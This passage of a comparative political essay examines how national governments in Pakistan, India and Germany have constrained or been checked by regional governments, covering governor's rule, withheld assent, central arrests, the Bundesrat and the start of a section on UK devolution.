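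The PTI's chairman, Gohar Ali Khan, and several others challenged the takeover in the Peshawar High Court. They argued, among other things, that the centre needed a resolution from the provincial assembly before it could declare this kind of emergency. The High Court never ruled on this argument. On 5 November the Federal Constitutional Court, which Parliament had created a year earlier by constitutional amendment, suspended all constitutional petitions filed in the High Court since 12 October. The High Court then removed the challenges from its list, including petitions for the release of Afridi and the assembly's speaker (Ali, 2026, *PHC strikes off petitions against governor's rule*).

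The suspension was so broad that the provincial bar council objected, even though a group friendly to the national government led the council. On 16 November the Constitutional Court let the High Court hear ordinary petitions again. Malik (2026), in *PTI fails to secure relief from constitutional court*, reports that the Constitutional Court withheld every case about the emergency, governor's rule or the detentions from the High Court, then adjourned without setting a date. The province's own lawyer had asked the Constitutional Court to keep the suspension in place. Governor's rule had put the centre in charge of the provincial government's legal office, so the province could no longer sue on its own behalf.

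India's Article 356 bars the centre from interfering with a High Court during President's Rule. In Uttarakhand, the state's own judges were the first to rule against the centre. In Pakistan's Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, no court had examined the government's evidence almost eight weeks after the proclamation.

Governor's rule needs Parliament's approval every two months, and a joint sitting on 8 December is due to vote on an extension. On 2 December the parliamentary affairs minister said that governor's rule would last six months, but that the state of emergency would continue until terrorism had been completely eliminated (Geo News, *Governor's rule in KP to end after six months, says minister*, 2026). The emergency proclamation gives Parliament the provincial assembly's power to make laws, so the PTI could return to office in April 2027 and still have little control over the province.

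## Can the centre control states without dismissing them? India since 2014

A state government can stay in office and still lose much of its power. Since Narendra Modi became prime minister in 2014, the centre has seldom used President's Rule against opposition governments in the states, but has had other ways to weaken them. Governors have held up state bills, central investigators have arrested chief ministers, ministries have stopped grants, and Parliament has turned a state into two centrally controlled territories.

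### Governors who hold back bills

A bill passed by a state assembly needs assent, normally from the governor, to become law. Under Article 200 of the constitution, the governor may sign it, send it back to the assembly, or reserve it for the president, who follows the national cabinet's advice. Governors should return bills "as soon as possible", but the constitution sets no deadline, so a governor can block a bill by doing nothing.

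In Tamil Nadu, bills went unsigned by Governor R. N. Ravi while the DMK, a regional party opposed to the BJP, ran the state. Most of the ten bills in dispute would have let the state government choose the heads of public universities, a power Ravi held. After the state sued, he refused assent to the ten bills in November 2023. The assembly passed them all again within days, and he reserved them for the president's consideration.

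On 8 April 2025 two Supreme Court judges ruled that this was illegal. They held that a governor must sign a bill that the assembly has passed a second time. According to the Deccan Herald, they gave governors one month to sign such a bill and three months to withhold or reserve a new bill against the state government's advice. Rozana Spokesman's *Supreme Court Advisory Clarifies Limits on Governors' and President's Powers* (2025) reports that the judges also gave the ten bills "deemed assent", which made them law without a signature.

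On 13 May the president used a procedure for seeking legal advice to send the court fourteen general questions about governors' powers. The centre did not ask the court to review its April ruling, but the opposing states called the questions an appeal in disguise. Five judges disagreed in the Supreme Court of India's *Assent, Withholding or Reservation of Bills by the Governor and the President* (2025), writing that the April ruling conflicted with earlier decisions, some by larger benches, and had left the law in confusion.

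At the hearing, the states split by party. Lawyers for seven states run by the BJP and its allies spoke after the centre's lawyer, and lawyers for six states run by other parties spoke after Tamil Nadu's. Three of the seven, Odisha, Uttar Pradesh and Goa, sent lawyers who were also law officers of the national government. Madison expected officials to defend the powers of their own office, but in this case party loyalty seems to have mattered more.

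On 20 November 2025, the judges gave their opinion that courts could not set deadlines for governors or the president, or deem a bill to have received assent. The Wire quoted them as saying that fixed timelines were "strictly contrary to the elasticity that the constitution has preserved". Courts could still apply limited scrutiny to "prolonged, unexplained, indefinite inaction", according to the Supreme Court Observer.

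Verfassungsblog's *A De Facto Union Veto* (2025) argues that the opinion lets the centre block state laws. A governor who dislikes a bill can reserve it for the president even after the assembly has passed it twice. The president can also return the bill, and Article 201 does not require the president to sign it if the assembly passes it again. The judges noticed this gap but did not resolve it because nobody had asked them about it.

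The opinion has a reasonable legal basis, since the deadlines that the two judges set in April are not in the constitution. A governor may also have good reason to reserve a bill, such as a conflict with national law. But the remaining protection covers only a failure to decide. A court can order a governor to decide on a bill, which does not help a state whose bill the president has refused on the cabinet's advice.

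It is also unclear how much of the April ruling survives. The Leaflet's *No timelines for Governor/President to act on Bills for assent* reports that the five judges overruled it. According to Verfassungsblog, an advisory opinion cannot overrule it, so Tamil Nadu nominally keeps its ten laws, but future judges may ignore the ruling's reasoning.

### Arresting state leaders

Two central agencies investigate most corruption cases against Indian politicians. The Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI) generally needs a state's consent to work there, and many opposition-run states have withdrawn their standing consent. The Enforcement Directorate, which pursues money laundering, needs no consent. Its suspects also struggle to get bail, because a judge must first find reasonable grounds to believe they are not guilty.

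The Enforcement Directorate arrested two chief ministers shortly before the 2024 national election. Hemant Soren of Jharkhand resigned on 31 January, just before his arrest. Arvind Kejriwal of Delhi, arrested on 21 March over the licensing of liquor shops, refused to resign and remained chief minister in prison.

Soren got bail in June, returned to office in July and won the state election in November. Kejriwal was released for three weeks in May to campaign, then got bail in September. His bail terms barred him from his office, and he resigned within days. In February 2025 the BJP won the Delhi election for the first time since 1993. Other grievances against Kejriwal's party also contributed to its defeat, and Soren's victory shows that an arrest does not reliably turn voters against a leader.

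In 2022 the Indian Express counted 121 prominent politicians whom the Enforcement Directorate had acted against since 2014. Of these, 115 belonged to the opposition, compared with 14 of 26 under the previous, Congress-led government. In 2024 the newspaper found 25 politicians who had joined the BJP or its allies while facing corruption investigations. The cases against 23 of them had since closed or stalled. The government told Parliament in March 2025 that the Enforcement Directorate had brought 193 cases against politicians in ten years and won two convictions.

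Modi has replied that politicians account for only about 3% of the agency's cases. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain why nearly all of those politicians are his opponents. Some of the accused may well be guilty. The pattern of closing cases after the accused switch parties is harder to defend, because switching parties should not affect the evidence.

The Constitution (130th Amendment) Bill, introduced in August 2025 and now before Parliament, would remove a prime minister, chief minister or other minister on the 31st day of detention on serious charges, even without a conviction. Under this rule, Kejriwal would have lost his post in April 2024. Prabhasakshi's *Kejriwal जैसा उदाहरण दोबारा ना बने* (2026), a Hindi article, presents the bill as a way to prevent another case like his.

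The bill applies equally to prime ministers, but a prime minister's own government controls the central agencies. The BJP member who chairs the committee examining the bill said it was meant to stop corruption and keep criminals out of politics (Nair, 2026, *JPC defers PM-CM removal bill's adoption for more talks*). The opposition calls it a tool for destabilising the governments it runs, and most opposition parties have stayed off the committee.

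In July 2026 a draft committee report proposed suspending ministers instead of removing them. The Pioneer's *Panel reworks Bill to remove Chief Ministers* (2026) reports that the suspension would end if a court acquitted the minister or the prosecution failed to proceed within a set period. Suspension could keep ministers out of office for longer than the seemingly harsher original bill, which would let them return after leaving custody. Under the draft proposal, a minister out on bail might stay suspended until the end of a slow trial.

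Even some ruling-party members voted against parts of the draft, and the committee put off adopting it. The new deadline is the first day of the last week of Parliament's winter session (Mishra, 2026, *JPC examining bill to remove PM, CMs gets extension*). The session ends on 30 December, according to Outlook India's *Parliament To Meet For 10 Days In Winter Session From Dec 21*, so the report should be due around 28 December 2026.

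### Stopping the money

In March 2022 the centre stopped paying West Bengal for a national scheme that guarantees paid work to rural households. It cited fraud, and the law allows it to stop payments when officials misuse the money. The Trinamool Congress, a regional party led by Mamata Banerjee, then governed the state. In 2024 her government began paying more than two million workers their overdue wages from its own budget.

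The Calcutta High Court ordered the scheme to resume from August 2025, and the Supreme Court rejected the centre's appeal that October. The judges accepted that the centre could act against fraud, but not that it could halt the scheme across a whole state indefinitely. West Bengal won its case after more than three and a half years, about six months before the next state election.

Grants can also come with political conditions. The centre held back more than 21 billion rupees of school funding from Tamil Nadu, which had refused to join a programme tied to the national education policy. Tamil Nadu objected partly because it saw the policy as a way to promote Hindi, and it sued. Kerala's left-wing government, which also opposed the programme, signed up in October 2025 to get its own funds released, then put the agreement on hold when a coalition partner protested. These cases support Gardner's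 warning that regions dependent on conditional grants are badly placed to resist.

### Changing what a state is

In Jammu and Kashmir, the centre combined President's Rule with an ordinary law. The state, India's only Muslim-majority one, had special autonomy under Article 370 of the constitution. The governor dissolved its assembly in November 2018, and President's Rule began the next month.

Before Parliament changes a state's borders, the president must ask the state's assembly for its views, though Parliament need not follow them. Jammu and Kashmir had no assembly in August 2019, so Parliament gave its own views on the state's behalf. Within two days, Parliament had approved the end of the state's autonomy and a law splitting the state into two union territories, which are under much closer central control. The new territory of Jammu and Kashmir would have an elected assembly but no control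 over its police, while Ladakh would have no assembly. The authorities cut off phones and the internet and detained three former chief ministers.

In December 2023, more than four years later, the Supreme Court upheld the end of the state's autonomy and the creation of Ladakh. It did not decide whether Parliament may turn an entire state into union territories, because the centre's lawyer had promised to restore Jammu and Kashmir's statehood. Voters there elected an opposition government in October 2024, but an official order reported in Webindia123's *President Murmu amends Inter-State Council Order to include Governors, LGs* (2026) still treated Jammu and Kashmir as a union territory in September 2026.

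The BJP had promised for decades to end Article 370, which the constitution labels temporary, and it won the 2019 national election on a manifesto that repeated the promise. Several regional parties voted for the change, including Kejriwal's, even though it was demanding statehood for Delhi. In de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, regions protect themselves by treating an attack on one as an attack on all, which these parties did not do.

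In May 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that Delhi's elected government controlled most of the city's civil servants. Eight days later the centre took that control back by executive ordinance, which Parliament turned into law in August. Delhi has always had weaker protection than a full state, but the episode shows how quickly the centre can undo a court ruling when it can rewrite the underlying law.

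### From 21 states in 2018 to West Bengal in 2026

The centre needs none of these methods in states that the ruling party already governs. The BJP and its allies held 21 of India's 29 states in early 2018. By the end of 2019 they had lost several large ones, including Rajasthan, Madhya Pradesh and Maharashtra. They recovered Madhya Pradesh in 2020 and Maharashtra in 2022 after legislators changed sides, without a new election.

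In May 2026 the BJP won West Bengal for the first time, with 207 of 294 seats. The Italian newspaper Il Post reported that the party then governed 21 of India's 36 states and territories, with over 70% of the population. That count appears to include governments the party shares with allies, and its total differs from the one used in the 2018 figure. Five of the 36 are territories with no elected government, so the better comparison is 21 out of 31.

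Before the West Bengal election, the Election Commission carried out its first intensive revision of the state's voter roll since 2002. The draft roll of December 2025 left out about 5.8 million of 76.6 million names, though the total changed again before the vote. The commission said these people had died, moved away, registered twice or failed to respond. The Trinamool Congress said the revision was disenfranchising genuine voters.

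The draft deletions average nearly 20,000 per constituency. Many were surely correct after more than twenty years, but if a quarter were mistakes, a typical seat would have lost about 5,000 eligible voters, enough to decide a close race. But the BJP could have lost 59 of its seats and kept its majority, so the deletions could explain the whole victory only if they fell heavily on its opponents' supporters in dozens of close seats.

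The party that had governed West Bengal for fifteen years broke up within weeks. *West Bengal's political crisis and future of Indian federalism* (2026), an opinion article in The Siasat Daily, reports that 20 of the party's 28 members in the national lower house joined the almost unknown Nationalist Citizens Party of India, which then backed the BJP-led alliance. In the state assembly, 64 members formed a separate group.

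Indian law normally removes legislators who leave their party, but makes an exception when two-thirds of the party's legislators support a merger. For 28 members that means 19, and there were 20 rebels. The article blames BJP strategists for the split. The rebels may also have seen little future in a party that had just lost power in its state. Michel's work suggests that regional office gives a party the resources to keep its national legislators loyal.

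Those 20 seats may have mattered on 1 December 2026, when the lower house passed a constitutional amendment that expands the house and reserves a third of its seats for women. *Lok Sabha Passes Delimitation, Quota Bills 363–166 Amid Cross-Voting* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the amendment received ten votes more than the two-thirds it needed. Assuming the 20 defectors voted for it with their new allies, it would have failed if they had voted against it, but still passed if they had abstained.

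Opposition parties supplied votes too. *Constitution 132nd Amendment Bill passed with 363 votes* (Nair, 2026) reports that the DMK supported the bill. Southern states had long feared that new constituencies would cost them influence, because their populations have grown more slowly than the north's. According to *With Rajya Sabha nod, Parliament passes Delimitation Bill linked to women's reservation* (The New Indian Express, 2026), the plan gives every state 50% more seats. That would leave their shares about the same, so a southern party could support the bill out of self-interest, although the opposition also alleged bribery and intimidation. *INDIA Bloc Rift Deepens* (Sruti, 2026) reports that two other parties whose members backed the bill have since been shut out of the opposition's strategy talks.

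### The BJP's case that voters decided

The BJP responds that it governs most of India because Indians vote for it. In the magazine column *Modi govt turns 12*, Sharma (2026) likewise argues that the party's national message prevails unless regional parties can offer a better story.

The election record supports this. The BJP lost its national majority in 2024, which would be unlikely if it could control elections. Opposition parties won West Bengal in 2021, Punjab in 2022, Karnataka and Telangana in 2023, and Jharkhand in 2024, in several cases while central agencies were investigating their leaders. Karnataka is the only southern state the BJP has led, and it lost that state to Congress.

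Voters can prefer the BJP and still face an unfair choice. A party has less to show voters at the next election if its leaders are in jail, its laws are unsigned and its workers are unpaid. The BJP's losses in 2018 and 2019 suggest that these pressures don't decide every election. They may decide close ones, but nobody has measured how many.

### How states have resisted

The clearest case of states refusing to cooperate concerns citizenship. In December 2019 Parliament passed a law that gives non-Muslim migrants from Pakistan, Bangladesh and Afghanistan a faster route to citizenship. Critics feared that the centre would combine it with a national register of citizens, so that Muslims without papers could lose their citizenship while others could regain theirs under the new law.

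Kerala and West Bengal stopped work on the National Population Register, which could have been the first step towards a national register of citizens. They could do this because state employees would have had to collect the data from house to house. Kerala's assembly called for the repeal of the Citizenship (Amendment) Act 2019, and in January 2020 Kerala became the first state to challenge it in the Supreme Court. Other opposition-run states passed resolutions against the Act.

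The centre did not issue the rules needed to apply the 2019 Citizenship (Amendment) Act until March 2024. The delay was partly due to opposition from the states, but mass protests and the pandemic also contributed. The rules largely bypassed state officials by giving the work to the centre's own staff. Applicants use a national website, a committee led by a postal official checks their documents, and another led by a census official decides whether to grant citizenship.

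The states' refusal to cooperate has worked better against the register than against the citizenship law. The central government would need far more people to survey over a billion residents without state employees than to process online applications for citizenship.

### What the Bommai ruling still protects

The Bommai ruling of 1994 still makes it risky for the centre to dismiss a state government that has a majority. BJP politicians repeatedly called for President's Rule in West Bengal under Banerjee, but the centre never imposed it, and she stayed in office until she lost an election.

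The Bommai ruling protects a state government much less when the centre's allies can first break up its majority. In June 2022 most legislators in Maharashtra's ruling Shiv Sena party rebelled against the chief minister, Uddhav Thackeray. The governor ordered a floor test, which the Bommai judges had prescribed to protect chief ministers from governors, and Thackeray resigned rather than face it. In May 2023 five Supreme Court judges found that the governor had lacked good grounds for ordering the test, but said they could not restore Thackeray because he had resigned.

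The ruling also does not protect a state when the governor leaves its bills unsigned or the centre stops its grants, because its government is still in office. In Jammu and Kashmir the centre did use President's Rule, but judges did not examine what Parliament had done under it until four years after the state was abolished.

Opposition states can no longer use their legislatures to block amendments to the division of powers, because the BJP and its allies now run well over half of the states. The bill on jailed ministers probably doesn't need the states' approval, because it changes the rules for holding office, not the division of powers. In July 2026 Congress was confident that the BJP lacked the two-thirds majority in Parliament needed to pass it (Ranjan, 2026, *Congress says it will fight proposed constitutional amendment on removal of CMs*). The December vote makes that less certain,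 though parties that accepted more seats and a quota for women may not vote to make their own chief ministers easier to remove.

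## Can regions block national laws and withhold administration? Germany's Länder and Bundesrat

An Indian state government has no vote when the national parliament passes a law that weakens it. Germany's Land governments vote on federal laws in the Bundesrat, and their officials carry out most federal laws. A chancellor who wants to change how Germany is run therefore has to deal with the Länder both when passing laws and when carrying them out, though their right to refuse is more limited than it first appears.

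### How the Bundesrat votes

Germans elect the Bundestag, the lower house, which elects the chancellor. Each Land government sends some of its own ministers to the Bundesrat and tells them how to vote, so a Land election that changes the government also changes the Bundesrat. Larger Länder have more votes, but not in proportion to their populations. Bremen has three for about 700,000 people, and North Rhine-Westphalia has six for about 18 million.

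| Votes per Land | Länder | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Baden-Württemberg, Bavaria, Lower Saxony, North Rhine-Westphalia | 24 |
| 5 | Hesse | 5 |
| 4 | Berlin, Brandenburg, Rhineland-Palatinate, Saxony, Saxony-Anhalt, Schleswig-Holstein, Thuringia | 28 |
| 3 | Bremen, Hamburg, Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, Saarland | 12 |

A Land has to cast all its votes the same way. If its ministers disagree in the chamber, its votes are invalid, according to the Bundesrat's *Plenary Session Voting*. Every decision needs an absolute majority, 35 of the 69 votes, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

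Abstentions are common because most Länder have coalition governments, and the partners usually agree in advance to abstain when they can't settle on a position. An abstention helps defeat a law when the Bundesrat is voting on whether to approve it, but helps the law survive when the vote is on whether to object.

### Vetoes and objections

Some federal laws need the Bundesrat's consent, mainly those that affect the Länder's finances or administration. If the Bundesrat refuses, the bill fails. According to the Bundestag, even a unanimous vote of its members cannot override the refusal.

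The Bundesrat can only object to other laws, and the Bundestag can override an objection with an absolute majority of its members. But if two-thirds of the Bundesrat (46 votes) objects, the Bundestag needs a two-thirds majority too. Opposition parties with that many votes could therefore block almost anything the chancellor proposed. The closest they have come since 1991 was 43 votes, in June 2005.

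Until 2006, a single clause telling Land offices how to process applications could make a whole law subject to the Bundesrat's veto. A constitutional reform that took effect on 1 September 2006 let the federation write such clauses without consent, provided that the Länder may depart from them. In return, the Länder gained a veto over laws that make them pay for benefits or services. Zohlnhöfer, in *Föderalismusreform und die Entwicklung der Zustimmungsbedürftigkeit von Bundesgesetzen*, recalls that some people hoped the reform would cut the share of laws needing consent by up to half. Figures from the Bundestag (2026) show a smaller drop:

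| Bundestag term | Laws that needed consent | Objections the Bundestag overrode | Laws the Bundesrat stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | 56.6% | 4 of 5 | 10 |
| 1994–1998 | 59.2% | 14 of 15 | 11 |
| 1998–2002 | 54.8% | 4 of 7 | 10 |
| 2002–2005 | 50.6% | 22 of 22 | 5 |
| 2005–2009 | 41.8% | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| 2009–2013 | 38.3% | 1 of 1 | 4 |
| 2013–2017 | 35.8% | none made | 2 |
| 2017–2021 | 37.8% | none made | 1 |
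| 2021–2025 | 34.7% | none made | 2 |

The share fell by about a third between the last full term before the reform and the most recent one, and it had started to fall earlier. Objections also do little to stop a chancellor with a firm majority. Gerhard Schröder's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens overrode all 22 that it faced between 2002 and 2005.

A government can sometimes avoid the veto by putting the provisions that need the Bundesrat's consent in a separate bill. Schröder's coalition did this in 2000 with its bill on same-sex partnerships. The part that created the partnerships needed no consent and became law, while the Bundesrat blocked the other part, which dealt with matters such as tax. The Federal Constitutional Court later accepted the split.

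The bigger gap is that the veto covers laws that affect the Länder's administrative and financial interests, but other laws, such as electoral law, can also endanger democracy. In 2023 Olaf Scholz's coalition rewrote the rules for electing the Bundestag without needing the Bundesrat's consent, despite strong opposition from the Christian Social Union (CSU), which governs Bavaria. The Constitutional Court struck down part of the new law in 2024. The court would be a stronger check than the Bundesrat on a chancellor who wanted to tilt elections.

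### Four votes from Brandenburg

In early 2002 Schröder wanted to open Germany to more skilled immigrants. His bill needed the Bundesrat's consent, which required 35 of its 69 votes. By the Bundestag's count, Länder governed only by his coalition's parties had 20 votes and Länder governed only by opposition parties had 31. The remaining 18 belonged to five Länder where the Social Democrats governed with a party outside the federal coalition.

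Schröder's government had faced this problem before. *Federalism Revisited*, an article on the dispute, explains that the government had either compromised with the opposition or offered money to Land governments that would otherwise have abstained. The article gives the government's tax reform as the last prominent case. A chancellor can evidently weaken this check with money, much as a president in Argentina can buy off a governor.

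When the Bundesrat voted on the immigration bill on 22 March 2002, three of the five mixed Länder supported it, which brought the total to 31. Bremen abstained. That left Brandenburg, where the Social Democrats governed with the Christian Democrats. One of its ministers said yes and another said no. The Bundesrat's president, a Social Democrat, then asked Brandenburg's premier, who said yes. The president counted all four of Brandenburg's votes in favour, which gave the bill exactly the 35 it needed.

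Länder run by the Christian Democrats and the CSU sued. In December the Constitutional Court struck down the law because Brandenburg had not voted as one. Schröder then had to negotiate with the opposition, and a more restrictive law took effect in January 2005, two years later than he had planned. The Länder had delayed and changed an ordinary policy of a democratic government.

### How far a Land can refuse to carry out federal law

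Lawmaking belongs to the Länder unless the constitution gives it to the federation, but in practice most of it lies with the federation, according to the Bundestag's *Statistik zur Gesetzgebung* (2025). Administration lies mostly with the Länder. They implement federal laws as if these were their own, with minimal federal oversight, according to the IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Federal Council* (2019). The federation has its own offices for some tasks, such as customs and defence, but Land and local officials do most of the rest.

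Article 83 of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* normally leaves the Länder to carry out federal laws, and Article 84 sets out how the federal government supervises them. The federal government may check whether a Land is applying a law correctly, but not whether it is doing so wisely. It can send commissioners to a Land's ministries, but it needs the consent of those ministries or, failing that, of the Bundesrat to send them to lower offices. If a Land doesn't correct a fault, the Bundesrat decides whether the Land has broken the law, and the Constitutional Court can review that decision. The federal government can give orders in individual cases only if a law passed with the Bundesrat's consent allows it.

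Article 85 covers a smaller group of tasks that the Länder carry out on the federation's behalf, including licensing nuclear plants. For these tasks, the federal ministry can demand files, tell the Land how to use its discretion and issue binding instructions.

The limits of such instructions became clear at Kalkar, near the Dutch border, where a fast-breeder reactor stood almost ready to run in the mid-1980s. The Social Democratic government of North Rhine-Westphalia would not grant the last licence. In 1988 the federal environment minister, a Christian Democrat, issued an instruction on how to handle the application, and the Land sued. The Constitutional Court ruled against the Land in 1990, holding that a Land must follow a valid instruction even if it thinks the content unlawful, except in extreme cases such as a grave danger to life. But the court also held that the Land must carry out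 the instruction itself, so the federal minister could not sign the licence in its place. In March 1991 the federal government gave up on the reactor, which had cost about seven billion marks and never produced any power. The Land's resistance was only part of the reason, but it delayed the reactor long enough for the Chernobyl disaster and rising costs to help turn opinion against it.

Federal law sometimes lets a Land act alone for a short period. A Land's interior ministry can, for example on humanitarian grounds, halt deportations of a particular group for up to three months, but needs the federal interior ministry's agreement for a longer halt. Otherwise, a Land cannot lawfully refuse to apply a federal law it dislikes, but it can interpret the law narrowly, assign few staff to it or challenge it in court.

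A chancellor could try to bypass the Länder by setting up federal offices. Under Article 87 of the Basic Law, the federation can create a central authority by ordinary law in any field where it may legislate. But to create regional and local branches for a new task, it must show urgent need and win the consent of the Bundesrat and a majority of all members of the Bundestag. This stricter rule protected the Länder well when serving the public required local offices, but it will protect them less if one central office can use software to handle applications from the whole country.

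### Adenauer's television company

The best-known case of the Länder stopping a chancellor began in the late 1950s. Germany had one television channel, run by broadcasters that the Länder had set up, and Konrad Adenauer thought it was biased against his government. In July 1960 he founded a company to run a second channel. The federation held just over half of the shares, and Adenauer's justice minister held the rest in trust for the Länder. None of the Länder took up their shares, not even those governed by his own Christian Democrats, and the company soon belonged entirely to the federation.

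Adenauer planned to begin broadcasting on 1 January 1961, less than nine months before a national election. Hamburg and Hesse went to the Constitutional Court, as did other Länder run by Social Democrats. On 17 December 1960 the judges issued a temporary order that stopped the launch, and on 28 February 1961 they ruled against the federal government on three grounds:

- **Powers.** The federation's authority over post and telecommunications covered transmitters, but not studios or programmes. Broadcasting itself was a matter for the Länder.
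- **Good faith.** The federal government had discussed its plans with Christian Democratic politicians from the Länder and left Social Democratic governments out. The judges held that it must treat all the Länder as partners, whichever party runs them.
- **Free broadcasting.** The constitution's guarantee of a free press and free broadcasting forbids the state to control a broadcaster, directly or indirectly.

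Adenauer told the Bundestag that his cabinet considered the judgment wrong, but he obeyed it. The Länder then founded a second channel themselves by treaty. That channel, ZDF, went on air in 1963 and still exists.

The temporary order was especially valuable because it came before the election. A later ruling would have let Adenauer campaign with a channel of his own. India's courts have often ruled after the political damage was done, as they did in the takeovers of Karnataka and Bihar. In de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, the centre treats some regions better than others so that they will not resist together. The principle of good faith allows German judges to treat some forms of that tactic as unlawful.

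The case is weaker evidence about a leader who would ignore the court or fill it with allies. The Länder have some protection against court-packing, because the Bundesrat elects half of the Constitutional Court's judges by a two-thirds majority. Since a constitutional amendment in 2024, one house can fill a vacancy if the other takes too long to agree on a candidate. This stops a minority from leaving seats empty, but it could also let a party with two-thirds of the votes in the Bundestag fill seats that belong to the Länder.

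### Changing the constitution and coercing a Land

A chancellor frustrated by the Länder could try to change the constitution. Under Article 79, this takes two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, or 46 of 69. The four largest Länder have 24 votes between them, exactly enough to block an amendment.

The eternity clause, also in Article 79, protects the division of the federation into Länder and their participation "in principle" in lawmaking, along with human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. It doesn't guarantee that any particular Land will continue to exist. Because it protects participation only in principle, the list of laws that need the Bundesrat's consent can also change. The 2006 reform shortened that list, and the Länder agreed because they gained new lawmaking powers in exchange. An aspiring autocrat would have to persuade Land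 governments holding 46 Bundesrat votes to give up power for something less attractive.

Federal coercion under Article 37 of the Basic Law would be the most drastic step the federation could take. The Bundesrat must consent before the federal government acts, whereas India's Parliament votes only after a takeover has begun. The Basic Law's drafters had reason for caution, since a national government had removed Prussia's government by decree in 1932. Legal scholars generally think the "necessary steps" that Article 37 allows could include issuing binding instructions, withholding money or sending a commissioner to do what the Land has failed to do, but not abolishing the Land or permanently removing its government.

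The federation has never needed this power, because disputes have gone to the Constitutional Court and the Länder have obeyed its rulings. As a result, nobody knows what steps the judges would permit, or how Land governments would vote if their own party governed the targeted Land.

### Party politics and deadlock

Critics of the Bundesrat complain that its members vote as party politicians and use a chamber meant for the Länder to obstruct the government, and the record gives them some support. The Bundesrat stopped 45 laws between 1990 and 2025. Thirty-six of them failed before the autumn of 2005, and during those years the federal coalition nearly always lacked a reliable majority in the chamber. None failed in the next four years, when Angela Merkel governed with the Social Democrats and had such a majority most of the time.

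Party rivalry, though, helps restrain a chancellor. Madison's critics argue that politicians care more about their party than about their office, but in the Bundesrat the interests of party and office often coincide. The risk is that one party or coalition will control both houses. This has been rare. By the Bundestag's count, federal coalitions had a dependable majority of 35 or more votes for only about five years in total between 1991 and 2025, and never after July 2010.

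The Bundesrat may veto a law for reasons that have little to do with restraining the federal government or defending liberty. Two of the three laws it stopped between 2017 and 2025 concerned security. One dealt with the Federal Police and the other, in 2024, with investigators' powers against terrorism. Christian Democrats helped to stop the second partly because they thought it too weak, though their votes still denied the federal government new powers.

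Another complaint is that joint decisions cause deadlock. Reutter's *Struktur und Dauer der Gesetzgebungsverfahren des Bundes* describes this as one of the central arguments for the 2006 reform. Helmut Kohl's last term, from 1994 to 1998, makes the complaint look exaggerated. His government passed more than 90% of its bills, although the opposition led a majority in the Bundesrat and nearly 60% of the bills needed the Bundesrat's consent (Bräuninger and König 2000).

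A pass rate gives a minor treaty the same weight as a tax reform. The 11 laws that failed in those years included two versions of Kohl's income tax reform, the centrepiece of his domestic programme. The pass rate also omits whatever ministers never proposed because they expected to lose. Delayed and diluted policy is therefore a real drawback, and Bednar's warning that governments grow frustrated with safeguards that punish too often applies here. Voters can grow frustrated too, and an aspiring autocrat could promise to remove the safeguards.

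### The Bundesrat after the 2026 elections

By the Bundestag's count, Chancellor Friedrich Merz's coalition of Christian Democrats, the CSU and Social Democrats began in May 2025 with only 12 dependable Bundesrat votes, from Berlin, Hesse and Saarland. Saxony, with four votes, had a minority government of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats. In the remaining Länder, with 53 votes, at least one of the coalition's parties governed alongside a party from outside it. Merz therefore has to seek support for each bill. He usually finds it, but on 8 May 2026 bills on tax advisers and debt counselling failed to win a majority, according to the Bavarian state chancellery's record, *Bundesratssitzungen* (2026).

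Five Länder with 21 votes between them held elections in 2026: Baden-Württemberg and Rhineland-Palatinate in March, then Saxony-Anhalt, Berlin and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern in September. These elections alone could not have given Merz a majority. Even if his coalition's parties had formed all five governments without outside partners, their dependable votes would have risen from 12 to 29.

In Saxony-Anhalt, the AfD won 39 of the 83 seats. Its candidate for premier, Ulrich Siegmund, needs 42 votes to win in the first or second ballot, and the first is due on 8 December. Hürriyet Daily News' *AfD seeks first state premiership in Saxony-Anhalt vote* reports that he claimed to have enough support from other parties but would not name his supporters. In October the parliament elected an AfD member as its president by 48 votes to 29, according to Xinhua's *Saxony-Anhalt elects first AfD state parliament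 president in Germany* (2026). At least nine members of other parties must have voted for the AfD candidate, which gives Siegmund some grounds for confidence. On 7 December those parties were still searching for a joint candidate against him, according to The Straits Times' *German parties hunt for consensus candidate to block AfD's Siegmund* (2026).

An AfD premier would change little in the Bundesrat at first, since Saxony-Anhalt has four of the 69 votes. Andreas Bovenschulte, the Bremen premier who was then the Bundesrat's president, said in August that he saw no real way for one such government to derail its work. Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Bundesrat sieht sich gewappnet für mögliche AfD-Regierung* (2026) lists changes to the rules in 2025 that would help:

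- Two-thirds of the Bundesrat can now remove its president, the president's deputies or the head of a committee.
- At least two Länder, instead of one, must ask for an extra sitting.
- If the president and both deputies are absent, the longest-serving premier takes the chair, instead of the oldest.

Bovenschulte said that the changes were long overdue and had nothing to do with the AfD.

The AfD would have more influence within Saxony-Anhalt, where its ministers would be in charge of carrying out federal law. The rules that let North Rhine-Westphalia resist a federal instruction over Kalkar would also let an AfD government delay carrying out federal protections for refugees, for example. The federal government would have the same tools against it as against any other Land, and most of them are slow.

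The federal government can deal with one isolated Land much more easily than with several acting together. To coerce Saxony-Anhalt, it would need 35 of the 65 votes that the other Länder hold, which it could probably get if the breach were clear. An AfD that shared power in several Länder could make that harder even if no Land voted its way, because their coalition governments would have to abstain whenever the AfD disagreed with its partners. To block federal coercion this way, the AfD would need to be in governments that hold 35 votes, but 24 would be enough to block constitutional amendments and the Bundesrat's choice of judges. The five eastern Länder outside Berlin have 19 votes in total.

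## Can a national parliament take back regional power? Devolution in the United Kingdom

A British prime minister can cut the powers of regional governments with a majority in the House of Commons, whereas a German chancellor needs Land governments to vote for such a change. The House of Lords can delay most bills, perhaps for a year, but cannot stop them. Parliament has abolished elected regional bodies by majority vote before, including Northern Ireland's parliament in the 1970s and the Greater London Council in 1986. It could legally abolish the Scottish Parliament too, but an attempt to do so might well lead Scotland to leave the United Kingdom.

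### What Parliament gave and what it kept

The UK Parliament can take back regional power because of the rule of parliamentary sovereignty. UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Sovereignty* explains that Parliament can create or end any law, that courts generally cannot overrule its Acts, and that no Parliament can pass a law that a later one cannot change. Parliament can therefore repeal any promise it has made in law to a regional government.

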